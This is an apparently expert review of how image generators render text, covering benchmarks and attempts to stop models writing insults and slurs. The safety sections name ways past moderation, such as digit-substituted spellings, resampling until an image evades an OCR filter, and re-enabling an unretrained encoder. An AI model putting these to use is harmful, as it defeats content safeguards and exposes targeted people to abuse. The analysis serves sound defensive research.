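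They argue that inserting an explicit prompt may hide how a model fills in details that the prompt leaves out. To test this, they compared images of men generated from "a photo of a man" with images of men generated from "a photo of a person". A probe distinguished the two kinds of run with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Across eight such comparisons, accuracy ranged from 57 to 89 per cent.

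This criticism limits what the word swap can show more than it contradicts the result. When a user specifies "open", changing that word in the prompt is a fair way to find where it takes effect. Self-attention may play a larger part for words the model invents, but Zaleska and colleagues didn't test visual text. Their distinction between self-attention and cross-attention also doesn't fully apply to Stable Diffusion 3, whose joint attention combines the two in one layer.

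### Newer models and longer text

It is not known whether a few layers also choose the words in newer diffusion transformers. No published study seems to have repeated the word swap on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image, and the related studies of these models examine other kinds of content.

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) looked for the blocks (groups of layers) that carry information about artistic styles, celebrities, unsafe content, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals. They measured how much each prompt token adds to the image in each block. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character" instead of "the Batman", to see whether the content disappeared.

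The results differed between models and subjects. In SANA, a narrow set of blocks carried most of the information, while in PixArt-α it was more spread out. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities disappeared more readily than animals did. Given these differences, the finding that a single layer had a large effect on words in Stable Diffusion 3 may not be true of FLUX.

A model may also compensate for a change made in one block. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TexTailor*, set the prompt vectors to zero in one block at a time and tested colour, shape and position on 633 prompts. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, this did the most damage in the earlier blocks. Qwen-Image was sensitive mainly in its first and last few blocks, and its later blocks largely compensated for disruption in the middle. If Qwen-Image handles words similarly, a swap at one middle layer could fail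 even if that layer normally helps to transmit the word.

Different methods also identify different layers in the same model. *Seg4Diff* (2025) finds that prompt words match image regions especially closely at layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and at layers 12 and 17 of FLUX. In Stable Diffusion 3, layer 9 is next to layer 10, the layer that affected visual text. But *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) blocks the prompt in three consecutive layers at a time and finds the largest effect at layers 18 to 20 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 of FLUX. Neither method can replace a word swap, because *Seg4Diff* measures where prompt words and image regions match, and *Concept Removal* measures how much the image degrades without the prompt.

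The newer models complicate such a test in two ways. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) reports that the prompt vectors in Stable Diffusion 3, 3.5 and FLUX lose information about the prompt as they pass through the layers. A swap may therefore work better at an earlier layer simply because the prompt vectors there still contain more information about the word. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a second route by which the prompt affects the image in FLUX. A single CLIP vector summarises the whole prompt and adjusts the processing inside the blocks. Replacing only the keys and values would not remove the old word's influence on that vector.

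The evidence on longer text is also incomplete. Staniszewski and colleagues swapped texts of one to eight words, and the average F1 score rose from 0.38 for one word to 0.49 for eight. Two long texts share more letters by chance, however, so the higher score doesn't mean that longer text transferred better. The CLIP score for the requested text fell from 0.75 to 0.70, and some published examples lack letters or whole words. Swapping several words is evidently possible, but these scores don't measure how often every word comes out right.

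*FreeText* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied where Qwen-Image and FLUX place paragraph-length text, but not how they select the words. It used attention maps, which show how much weight each image position gives to each token, to predict where a requested text would appear. The overlap between the predicted and actual regions, divided by their combined area, was 0.56, compared with 0.50 for maps based only on the tokens of the requested text.

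They then blended a printed version of the text into the predicted region during the earlier part of generation. On long English texts, this raised text similarity from 0.63 to 0.71 for Qwen-Image and from 0.60 to 0.69 for FLUX. The models' attention is thus a usable guide to where a long text will go, but their letters still improve when a program supplies the shapes.

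## Benchmarks of how well current systems write

By late 2026, the best image generators spelled nearly all the words correctly in short passages and on posters with several pieces of text. Developers now commonly report results on two benchmarks, CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench. FLUX.1-dev, a 2024 model, gets only about half the words right on CVTG-2K.

### What the two benchmarks measure

*X-Omni* (2025) introduced LongText-Bench, which tests how well models write whole passages in images. It has 160 prompts in eight categories. Half are for shorter texts, mostly 10 to 30 words in English or 20 to 40 characters in Chinese. The rest are for longer texts, mostly 30 to 50 words in English or more than 60 characters in Chinese. The language model GPT-4o wrote the prompts, and people reviewed them.

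The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B then reads each generated image. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes the score as a recall measure, which means the share of requested words that the reader finds:

score = Σ_w min(r_w, f_w) / Σ_w r_w

r_w is the number of times the prompt requests the word w, and f_w is the number of times the reader finds it. For Chinese, w stands for a character instead of a word. Word order doesn't affect the score, and extra words cost nothing. If the prompt asks for "no dogs on the beach" and the image reads "dogs on the beach no entry", the score is a perfect 1.

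CVTG-2K tests how well a model writes two to five separate pieces of text in one image, such as an advertisement, a meme or a street scene. Its main score is word accuracy, the share of words written correctly. Chen and colleagues, who developed LLaDA-Image, report this score separately for images with two, three, four and five pieces of text, and as an average.

### Results in late 2026

*Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), from NVIDIA, collects English results for many systems. The table shows a selection, in per cent.

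| Model | Developer | Year | Weights | LongText-Bench | CVTG-2K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseNova-U1.5 | SenseTime | 2026 | Open | 98.8 | 94.8 |
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | 2025 | Open | 96.3 | 89.3 |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | 2025 | Open | 94.3 | 82.9 |
| Z-Image | Alibaba | 2025 | Open | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | HiDream | 2026 | Closed | 98.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT Image 2 | OpenAI | 2026 | Closed | 96.0 | 90.0 |
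| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 2025 | Closed | 92.1 | 90.0 |
| Seedream 4.5 | ByteDance | 2025 | Closed | 98.9 | 89.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 2026 | Closed | 94.1 | – |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 2026 | Closed | 98.0 | 78.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 2025 | Closed | 97.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen-Image 3.0 | Alibaba | 2026 | Closed | 98.2 | – |

Open models do as well as closed ones on these tests. But the NVIDIA team ran only its own system and copied the other figures from developers' reports and leaderboards, using the lower figure where sources disagreed. Many of the scores therefore come from developers testing their own models with settings they chose. The table gives GPT Image 2 and Seedream 4.0 the same CVTG-2K score, 90.03, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

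Reported CVTG-2K scores for SenseNova models vary, and test conditions may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues list a preview version of SenseNova-U1.5 at 88.7 per cent, while the NVIDIA table lists the older SenseNova-U1 at 94.0 and the finished U1.5 at 94.8. The preview may have been weaker. The gap may also reflect different settings, because Chen and colleagues excluded results that relied on rewritten prompts or explicit reasoning.

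According to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), its developers also rewarded the model during training for producing text that OCR software could read, using about 60,000 prompts in English and Chinese. This probably improves the model's writing, but because the benchmarks use the same kind of measurement, their scores may overstate how well it writes in other situations.

Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 dev, Z-Image and LLaDA-Image are diffusion models, and FLUX.2 dev has the best CVTG-2K score of the four, at 89.3 per cent. SenseNova-U1.5 handles text and images in one network without a separate encoder, which fits several ways of generating images, so its scores shouldn't count as evidence about diffusion in particular. The same caution applies to the closed services. Diffusion isn't necessary for good writing, since the autoregressive model Emu3.5 scores 97.6 and 91.2 per cent.

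Unusually, both versions of Google's Nano Banana do very well on LongText-Bench but badly on CVTG-2K. Word accuracy alone can't show whether the models misspell words, leave them out or draw them in a style that the OCR software misreads.

### From correct words to correct signs

People usually need a whole sign to be right. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a sign with n words is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. At 82.9 per cent word accuracy, a five-word sign would be entirely correct about 39 per cent of the time (0.829⁵ ≈ 0.39).

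| Word accuracy | 5 words all correct | 10 words | 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.9% (Qwen-Image) | 39% | 15% | 2% |
| 89.3% (FLUX.2 dev) | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| 94.8% (SenseNova-U1.5) | 77% | 59% | 34% |

A gain of 12 points in word accuracy thus nearly doubles the share of usable five-word signs.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a difficult layout may cause a model to get several words wrong. At 82.9 per cent word accuracy, the share of five-word signs that are entirely correct could range from 14.5 per cent (1 − 5 × 0.171), if no sign had more than one wrong word, to 82.9 per cent, if every sign with an error had all five words wrong. At 94.8 per cent word accuracy, the range is 74 to 94.8 per cent, so most five-word signs are correct whether or not errors are independent.

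A user can also generate several images and keep the best. If each image has a 39 per cent chance of being correct, at least one of four would be correct about 86 per cent of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but some generators in the 2022 encoder experiments misspelled the same word in all four images. Still, anyone willing to check the results, including someone forging a document, can get more reliable text than the single-image scores suggest.

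Current models have little extra trouble when an image contains more separate pieces of text. LLaDA-Image's word accuracy falls from 89.2 per cent with two text regions to 85.7 with five. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports a drop from 87.8 to 82.2 for GPT Image 1 and a rise from 74.7 to 79.8 for Nano Banana 2.

### Near the top of LongText-Bench

The "MOSS-Image Technical Report" describes LongText-Bench as close to saturation, meaning that strong models score so near the maximum that the test hardly separates them. The texts in LongText-Bench average only 120 characters. The report introduces a harder test with 240 literary texts, half in English and half in Chinese. The shortest has 444 characters, nearly as many as the longest text in LongText-Bench (482).

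A model with a high word score can still make mistakes in many passages. By the same arithmetic as above, SenseNova-U1.5, which scores 98.8 per cent, would write a 30-word passage without error about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for Qwen-Image, which scores 94.3 per cent.

At this level, however, the reading software's own errors are large enough to matter. If it misses one word in a hundred, even perfect images average 99 per cent, so the order at the top of the table is weak evidence of which model writes best. Scores could also be too high, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model and may guess words from the scene. It is also Qwen-Image's text encoder, but nobody seems to have tested whether that affects Qwen-Image's score.

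Scores are hard to compare when different models read the images. *TextAlign* (2026) uses a newer reader, Qwen3.5-9B, and reports 94.1 per cent in English for a further-trained version of Z-Image-Turbo. The original Z-Image-Turbo scores 91.7 per cent in the NVIDIA table. The difference could come from the further training, the new reader, or both.

Text can be read correctly and still be badly drawn. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) warns that a model can score highly on LongText-Bench even when its text has visible flaws, and recommends adding human evaluation. In the Chinese examples in *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026), Qwen-Image often draws incomplete or corrupted characters, especially in longer lines. Training with an OCR reward made the text more readable, but a reward that checked each character's components preserved character structure better.

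### English, Chinese and other scripts

An image model that writes English well doesn't necessarily write Chinese well. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, GPT-Image 1 in its High setting scores 95.6 per cent on LongText-Bench in English and 61.9 per cent in Chinese. The scoring method doesn't explain this gap. If anything, it should favour Chinese, because one wrong letter makes a whole English word count as wrong, while a wrong Chinese character doesn't affect the characters around it. OpenAI released GPT-Image 1 in 2025, and its later models may have a smaller gap.

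Qwen-Image-2512, an updated version of Qwen-Image, scores 95.6 per cent in English and 96.5 in Chinese. Scores on ordinary passages are a poor guide to how well a model draws rare characters, though. The original Qwen-Image got most of these wrong in its developers' own test.

There is much less evidence on other scripts. *UltraText Bench* (2026) reviews earlier text benchmarks, and those whose languages it specifies mostly cover English and Chinese. High scores on them do not show how well a model writes Arabic, Hindi or Thai. A script with few training images could be much harder for a generator, as Greek and Russian were in the 2022 encoder experiments. Safety tests run only in English may also be misleading about what a model can write in another language.

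### Harder prompts

The prompts in LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K specify the exact words to draw. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) also tests prompts that leave part of the work to the system, such as a page with 12 rhyming lines that all end in "-ation". The benchmark has 801 prompts in nine areas, including text fidelity, which covers readable text under constraints such as font size or the inverted question mark in Spanish.

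Each prompt comes with easy and hard questions about the image, and the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash helps answer them. An image that fails any easy question scores zero. The strict score is the percentage of tasks in which the image passes every question, easy and hard.

| System | Text fidelity, strict | All nine areas, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 14.9 |
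| GPT-Image-2 | 20.8 | 10.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 19.0 | 15.1 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 65.4 | 40.5 |

The best image model failed more than half of the text tasks, but not all of these failures were spelling mistakes. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, failed about a third of the text tasks even though it wrote a web page for each prompt and a browser drew the letters from ordinary fonts. Many of the tasks must therefore be difficult for reasons other than letter shapes.

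The low scores also reflect how Hu and colleagues chose the prompts. They tested candidate prompts on five models, including GPT-Image-2 and Seedream 4.5, and kept the ones the models did badly on. They acknowledge that this may lower those five models' scores. It may also partly explain why Seedream 4.5 gets only 3.0 for text fidelity on this benchmark but 98.9 per cent on LongText-Bench.

Small differences between models' scores are unreliable. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time, its text score fell from 30.4 to 25.6, though its overall score barely changed. The automatic answers matched the majority answer from human annotators on 348 of 365 questions. But the team left tasks out of the scoring when the software couldn't locate what it had to check, which can happen when text is unrecognisable. Weaker models had more such tasks, so their scores may be too high.

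*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on human judgement. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees rated images without knowing which model had made them, and at least three rated each image. The team used more than 130,000 labelled images to train a judge model, which then scored 18 generators on 1,000 prompts. Each of 56 criteria receives a fail, a pass or an "excel", worth 0, 60 or 100 points.

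Text accuracy separated the 18 generators more than any other criterion. GPT Image 2, Seedream 5.0, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro and Nano Banana 2 were among the few that scored above 60 on text accuracy and the related criteria of cross-lingual generation and information graphics. Weaker models often scored below 35. Professional design prompts thus still reveal large differences in writing that LongText-Bench no longer shows among strong models.

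The judge model produces the published scores, and the human ratings are used to train and check it. Its overall ranking of the generators had a rank correlation with the human experts' ranking of 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English (1 means the same order). This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how often the judge recognises a misspelled word. Alibaba developed the benchmark and some of the models tested. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 Pro ranks fifth overall, but its text accuracy is 11.4 points above the average of the models ranked second to fourth.

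BizGenEval, a test of slides, charts, posters and other commercial designs, shows an even larger gap. In NVIDIA's collection of results, GPT Image 2 scores 83.2 out of 100, Qwen-Image 6.3 and FLUX.2 dev 4.9. The test also covers layout and knowledge, so a model can do badly even if it spells well.

### Systems that rewrite prompts and check drafts

Many systems now combine the image generator with language models. In the GenOlympiad experiment, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompt raised GPT-Image-2.5's text score from 30.4 to 62.2, probably because GPT-5.6 Sol worked out the wording first, for example by writing the 12 rhyming lines, and GPT-Image-2.5 only had to draw it. Rewriting with a smaller model, PromptEnhancer-32B, didn't help. The score was 26.9, about the same as in the repeat run without rewriting.

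NVIDIA's system also checks its drafts. A language model expands the request into a plan, and the image generator produces up to four candidates from it. A vision-language model then compares the candidates with the original request and keeps the best. The generator is autoregressive, but the method would work equally well with a diffusion model.

| Configuration | LongText-Bench | CVTG-2K |
|---|---|---|
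| Image generator alone | 94.3% | 84.1% |
| With NVIDIA's Nemotron models as agents | 97.0% | 89.6% |
| With GPT-6 as agent | 98.0% | 92.5% |

On CVTG-2K, the share of wrong words falls by about a third with the Nemotron models and by half with GPT-6. If errors are independent, GPT-6 raises the share of five-word signs with every word correct from 42 to 68 per cent. The NVIDIA team measured only complete configurations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better prompts and how much from choosing among drafts.

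For web pages, slides and similar designs, the system can write code that places the text instead of drawing the letters. A browser or office program then displays the text in an ordinary font, so the image generator can't misspell it, though the language model can still choose the wrong words.

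## Tests with offensive words: detection and changes to the model

Image models write offensive words about as well as ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues compared the two in 2025 with ToxicBench, a benchmark they built for insults, slurs and sexual terms in generated images. They scored the written words with the F1 score that ignores letter order, here multiplied by 100. FLUX scored 97.4 on offensive words and 99.3 on ordinary ones, and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 92.6 and 90.0. For DeepFloyd IF, SDXL and the autoregressive model Infinity, the gap was under two points. None of the five models avoids offensive words, so preventing them requires a filter or a change to the model.

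### How ToxicBench works

The benchmark has 218 sentence templates, which ask for a word on a sign, a T-shirt or a similar object. Kumar and colleagues started with 2,954 English words from two public lists. They scored each word with Detoxify, a program that rates how abusive a text is, and kept the 437 words that scored above 0.9 out of 1. Putting each word into every template gives 73,466 training prompts from 337 of the words and 21,800 test prompts from the other 100. A model retrained on the training prompts is therefore tested only on offensive words that were not in those prompts.

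The selection kept only words that Detoxify flags, so it favours any filter that uses Detoxify. It removed 85 per cent of the original list, including any offensive words that Detoxify failed to recognise.

To measure a change to a model, the team generates each image twice from the same prompt and starting noise, once before the change and once after. OCR software then reads both versions. A good change lowers the score for offensive words, doesn't change the score for ordinary words and doesn't spoil the picture.

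Models often add unrequested text. A model asked for one word on a newspaper, for example, may fill the whole page with print, and edit distance counts every extra letter as an error. Kumar and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, n-gram Levenshtein distance, which compares the requested text with every short run of neighbouring words in the image and keeps the smallest distance. If the requested word is "open" and the sign reads "open daily from nine", the ordinary edit distance is 16 and the n-gram distance is 0.

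### Detecting offensive words in a finished image

Kumar and colleagues ran three detectors on images from all five models. The multi-headed detector and the filter made for Stable Diffusion look for unsafe scenes, such as nudity or violence. The third extracts the words with OCR and passes them to Detoxify. The table shows the percentage of images each detector flagged, next to the model's F1 score on offensive words.

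| Model | F1 on offensive words | Multi-headed detector | Stable Diffusion filter | OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 97 | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 93 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 84 | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| Infinity | 76 | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| SDXL | 43 | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The two scene detectors miss most of these images. The Stable Diffusion filter uses CLIP to compare images with unsafe concepts, and Kumar and colleagues attribute its better result to CLIP's ability to read printed words. But a filter that blocked every image with text would score 100 per cent in this table. Kumar and colleagues report no test on images with harmless words, so it is unclear how many ordinary signs the Stable Diffusion filter would also block.

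OCR with Detoxify catches far more and generally works better on models that spell better. It still misses insults whose imperfect spelling confuses the OCR software but not a human reader. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OCR systems also often fail to extract the text in memes, so the problem extends beyond generated letters.

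SDXL often fails to write the requested word at all, and its 50 per cent figure apparently counts illegible scribbles as misses along with readable insults, so it isn't the share of readable insults that escape the check. Kumar and colleagues show examples of readable insults that escaped, but they don't count them. This matters less for FLUX, which gets nearly all the letters right, so most of the 9 per cent that escaped were probably recognisable. If misses were independent, someone who made ten such images with FLUX would have about a 62 per cent chance of getting at least one past the check (1 − 0.908¹⁰).

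Accidental misspellings should become rarer as generators improve, which would make OCR more effective. But a user can also ask for an insult with a letter replaced by a digit or a symbol, and a generator that spells well will draw it that way. ToxicBench doesn't test deliberate misspellings like these.

### Why a check on the prompt is not enough

Detoxify flags every offensive word in the ToxicBench prompts, compared with at most 91 per cent in the finished images. The 100 per cent is a result of how Kumar and colleagues chose the words, so it does not show that checking the prompt is the better solution. It also does not measure how well Detoxify detects words that are offensive only in some settings.

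None of the tested text detectors flagged "yellow fever", which is harmless on a hospital wall but can be offensive next to certain people. A list of forbidden words can't handle both cases, because blocking the phrase would also block legitimate health warnings.

A filter that checks the whole prompt could do better if the prompt described the people in the picture. But a prompt may ask only for a group of friends under a sign and leave their appearance to the model. In that case, the information that makes the words offensive doesn't exist until the model generates the picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) points out that the same prompt can lead to safe or unsafe images depending on the model and the starting noise.

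Checking prompts also has ordinary costs. It delays each request, and a strict classifier refuses some harmless ones.

### Moderators that process picture and text together

Vision-language models can in principle overcome both problems, because they process both the words and the scene in an image. Several developers have trained such models to moderate images, and others give a general-purpose model a written safety policy to apply to each image.

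*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested dedicated moderators and general models on images whose words and layout serve a harmful purpose, such as diagrams, records and app screens. The test set had 500 images that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless images in the same formats. When they received the image alone, the five dedicated moderators caught between 1.6 per cent (LlavaGuard) and 44 per cent (Shieldstral) of the harmful images. General models with a safety policy did better, with Qwen3-VL-8B catching 49.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 catching 62.6 per cent.

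Detection rose sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the single safety question in the instructions with separate checks for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual support for that harm, plus an exception for contexts that make the content harmless. The same two models then caught 80.4 and 90.8 per cent. The models hadn't changed, so many of their earlier misses can't have come from an inability to read the images. But the team designed the checks around its own definition of harm, so they may work less well on other material. Neither model wrongly flagged any of the 200 harmless images, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

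One moderator, Llama Guard 4, was also tested with both the prompt and the image. Its detection rate rose from 14.6 to 43.0 per cent, again without false alarms. The prompt is therefore useful evidence, though insufficient by itself, and a service that checks only the image ignores information it already has.

These rates may not apply to insults, which are easier to recognise than a harmful diagram. Zhu and colleagues cite ToxicBench but didn't run the moderators on it. The nearest comparison in *SingGuard* (2026) is Hateful Memes, a set of memes that often require a moderator to consider picture and words together. Hateful Memes was the hardest of six image tests for every moderator tested. The best F1 score, which combines the share of hateful memes caught with the share of flags that were correct, was 0.87.

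Moderation also misses hateful images more generally. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) had people label 1,500 images from five open models. Automated moderators were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed many harmful ones. They were especially weak on hate speech and stereotypes. The prompts asked for hateful scenes of all kinds, so the study doesn't show how much of this weakness involves visual text.

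### Four changes to the model

Kumar and colleagues also tried to change the model so that it wouldn't write offensive words. They adapted three existing methods and developed one of their own.

AURA comes from research on language models. It treats each neuron as a simple classifier and measures how well the neuron's output separates offensive prompts from harmless ones. It then weakens the neurons that separate them, and weakens the better classifiers more. Kumar and colleagues measured the neurons on ToxicBench's training prompts over all denoising steps.

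ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, retrains attention layers to steer away from a concept such as nudity. For a noisy image x_t, the retrained model learns to output

ε(x_t, t) − η · [ε(x_t, t, y) − ε(x_t, t)]

ε(x_t, t, y) is the original model's noise estimate when the prompt names the unwanted concept y, and ε(x_t, t) is its estimate without a prompt. The bracket is therefore the direction in which the concept changes the estimate. The minus sign reverses that direction, and η determines how strongly.

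Safe-CLIP retrains CLIP on 165,000 sets of safe images and captions with unsafe counterparts. Training moves the vectors of unsafe inputs towards those of their safe counterparts and keeps the safe vectors close to their original positions. Kumar and colleagues tried ten combinations of the weights that balance these two aims for text.

Their own method retrains CLIP's text encoder on written words. GPT-4 supplied a harmless replacement for each offensive word, as close as possible in meaning and spelling. Training then increases the similarity

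cos( M̂(x), M*(x′) )

x is a prompt with an offensive word, and x′ is the same prompt with the harmless replacement. M* is the original encoder, and M̂ is the copy that training changes. If this works, the diffusion network receives nearly the same vectors for the offensive word as for the harmless one. The team first tried to make the encoder "forget" offensive words without giving it replacements, but the loss was only about 10⁻⁹, too small for stable training at the computer's numerical precision.

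The table shows the F1 scores before and after each change. A positive number in the last column means that offensive words lost more points than ordinary ones, which is the intended result.

| Method | Tested on | Ordinary words | Offensive words | Extra loss on offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 | 4.6 |
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 | −1.3 |
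| Safe-CLIP | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 | 8.7 |
| Encoder fine-tuning | Stable Diffusion 3 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 | −6.5 |

By this measure, none of the methods is close to a usable solution. Ordinary words lose 24 to 32 points under the three changes to Stable Diffusion 3. Safe-CLIP shows the largest difference in the right direction. The ESD result is almost uninformative because Stable Diffusion 1.4 couldn't write legibly even before the change. Kumar and colleagues used this old model because ESD depends on a fixed noise schedule and doesn't work with Stable Diffusion 3.

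### Does encoder fine-tuning spare ordinary words?

Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that their method reduces offensive writing more than twice as much as ordinary writing holds only for their n-gram distance. That distance rose by 2.05 for offensive words (from 1.00 to 3.05) and by 0.75 for ordinary ones (from 1.70 to 2.45). The F1 score fell more for ordinary words, and the usual edit distance rose by about 4.6 for both.

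Unwanted extra text may explain part of the disagreement. The n-gram distance ignores extra words, whereas the other two measures penalise them. For ordinary words, the usual edit distance was 0.6 higher than the n-gram distance before fine-tuning and 4.5 higher afterwards. The retrained model may therefore often write an ordinary word almost correctly but surround it with stray letters, which is less serious than losing the word but still spoils a sign.

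The search for good training settings also gives little reason for confidence. Kumar and colleagues list 13 combinations of learning rate and training length. In eight of them, the retrained model had a higher F1 score on offensive words than on ordinary ones, the opposite of the goal. The best of the other results was 0.55 for offensive words and 0.65 for ordinary ones. They publish no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

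They also argue that the method generalises, because it changed how the model wrote 100 offensive words that were not in the training set. But ordinary words changed too. If the method had damaged the encoder's spelling information in general, the model would also write new offensive words less well, so the effect on these words doesn't prove that the encoder learned to single out offensive language.

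The comparison with Safe-CLIP is harder to judge by n-gram distance because the published figures are inconsistent. For ordinary words, the paper gives a value of 1.70 before Safe-CLIP, 1.05 after it and an increase of 2.75, which is the sum of the two values, not their difference. If 1.05 is correct, ordinary writing improved slightly, and Safe-CLIP looks much better than the paper suggests.

A more useful measure would be the share of images in which people still recognise the insult. An F1 score of 60 or 69 doesn't measure this, because it could result from a mixture of perfect insults and unrelated words, or from a set of insults that all have a few wrong letters. One of the published images made after fine-tuning still contains a vulgar phrase that is easy to read.

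### Why offensive spelling is hard to isolate

Safe-CLIP is much better at suppressing unsafe scenes than offensive words. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), which presents a successor, Safe-CLIP lowered the average score for unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 37.1 to 16.1 on a standard test. A method can suppress nudity by targeting visual features that most harmless pictures don't need, but an insult uses the same letters as other words, and the model has to draw them in the same way.

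The AURA experiments support this explanation. When applied to the attention layers of DeepFloyd IF, AURA lowered scores by 2.2 points for ordinary words and 2.5 for offensive ones. In SDXL, both scores fell by 7.9 points. In Infinity, scores fell by 13.1 points for ordinary words and 11.3 for offensive ones. FLUX's scores hardly changed, and it still scored 95.8 on offensive words.

Kumar and colleagues also weakened neurons only in Stable Diffusion 3's layer 10, the layer that strongly influences which word appears. When they multiplied the selected neurons' output by 0.15, ordinary words lost 18.0 points and offensive words lost 18.7. Information about the requested word passes through this layer, but apparently not in a form that lets AURA separate offensive words from ordinary ones.

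The same experiments weaken the case for the text encoder as the best place to intervene. The main text reports that AURA worked best in the encoder's feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately. But the appendix reports that it worked better in the diffusion network's attention layers, and its figures support this. Offensive words lost 4.6 points more than ordinary ones when AURA changed those attention layers, but only 0.6 more when it changed the encoder. The encoder is still a practical choice because it is small and many models use CLIP, but these results don't show that offensive words are easier to isolate there.

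Fine-tuning CLIP also leaves any other text encoder unchanged. Kumar and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 without its third encoder, T5-XXL, to remove a further source of offensive text. They describe T5-XXL's contribution as marginal, although it clearly improved the text in a test by Stable Diffusion 3's developers. A user who switches T5-XXL back on may restore much of the offensive writing, because nobody retrained that encoder. Qwen-Image and other models that use a language model as their encoder would need a separate version of the method.

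Newer research on removing concepts may offer better tools, but much of it isn't aimed at offensive words. *VisualErase* (2026) lists the targets of such methods as artistic styles, recognisable identities and explicit content. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the text encoder, and the changed encoder also works with FLUX without further training. This makes the method a good candidate for testing on ToxicBench, where results on ordinary words would show whether it avoids the damage that the 2025 methods caused.

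### Replacing the word at selected layers

Staniszewski and colleagues, in their 2025 study of the layers that choose the words, changed the prompt for those layers instead of retraining the model. A language model detects offensive wording in the prompt and either suggests a harmless version or replaces the word with asterisks. The selected layers receive this version, while all the others receive the original.

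They tested this on 400 prompts, each containing a word from a public list of obscenities. OCR software read the images, and a classifier gave the extracted text a toxicity score. The team compared the method with three alternatives:

- A negative prompt names the offensive word as something the model should avoid.
- Safe Diffusion steers every denoising step away from a list of unsafe concepts.
- A full prompt swap gives the harmless prompt to the whole model.

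The table shows the average toxicity score, where lower is better, followed by the structural similarity to the original image, where 1 means identical.

| Method | SDXL | DeepFloyd IF | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected layers only | 0.003 / 0.79 | 0.018 / 0.61 | 0.018 / 0.70 |
| Full prompt swap | 0.000 / 0.66 | 0.015 / 0.35 | 0.015 / 0.51 |
| Negative prompt | 0.052 / 0.71 | 0.250 / 0.37 | 0.407 / 0.53 |
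| Safe Diffusion | 0.222 / 0.81 | 0.555 / 0.73 | 0.571 / 0.86 |

Replacing the word at the selected layers removes nearly all the toxicity that the classifier can detect. In the earlier experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, a swap at layer 10 removed the old word well but was much worse at producing the new one. Safety depends on removing the old word, so the method works better here than those results might suggest.

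The low scores could also come from damaged insults that the OCR software misread, a weakness that Kumar and colleagues demonstrated. The F1 scores make this less likely. In Stable Diffusion 3, the offensive word scored 0.32 with the layer method and 0.30 with the full swap, where the model never received the word. The remaining match is therefore close to the overlap in letters that any two words have by chance. These scores may be unreliable, however, because the paper gives identical F1 and toxicity scores for DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3 with both methods, which may be a copying error.

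Safe Diffusion barely affects offensive words in images. Adding profanity, slurs and insults to its list of unsafe concepts lowered the toxicity score in Stable Diffusion 3 only from 0.571 to 0.568. Safe-CLIP and ESD, which also come from work on unsafe scenes, had similar results.

The full prompt swap is simpler and removes slightly more toxicity, so the argument for changing only a few layers depends on preserving the rest of the picture. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that people often swear to express anger or frustration, and a harmless prompt may lose that emotion. They generated pictures of a man holding a sign with abusive text and used software to rate his expression. The full swap made his face look less angry and more neutral, while the layer method didn't make it look more neutral. This helps users who want the emotion without the obscenity, but it doesn't make the output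 safer, because an angry scene could still be part of a hostile message.

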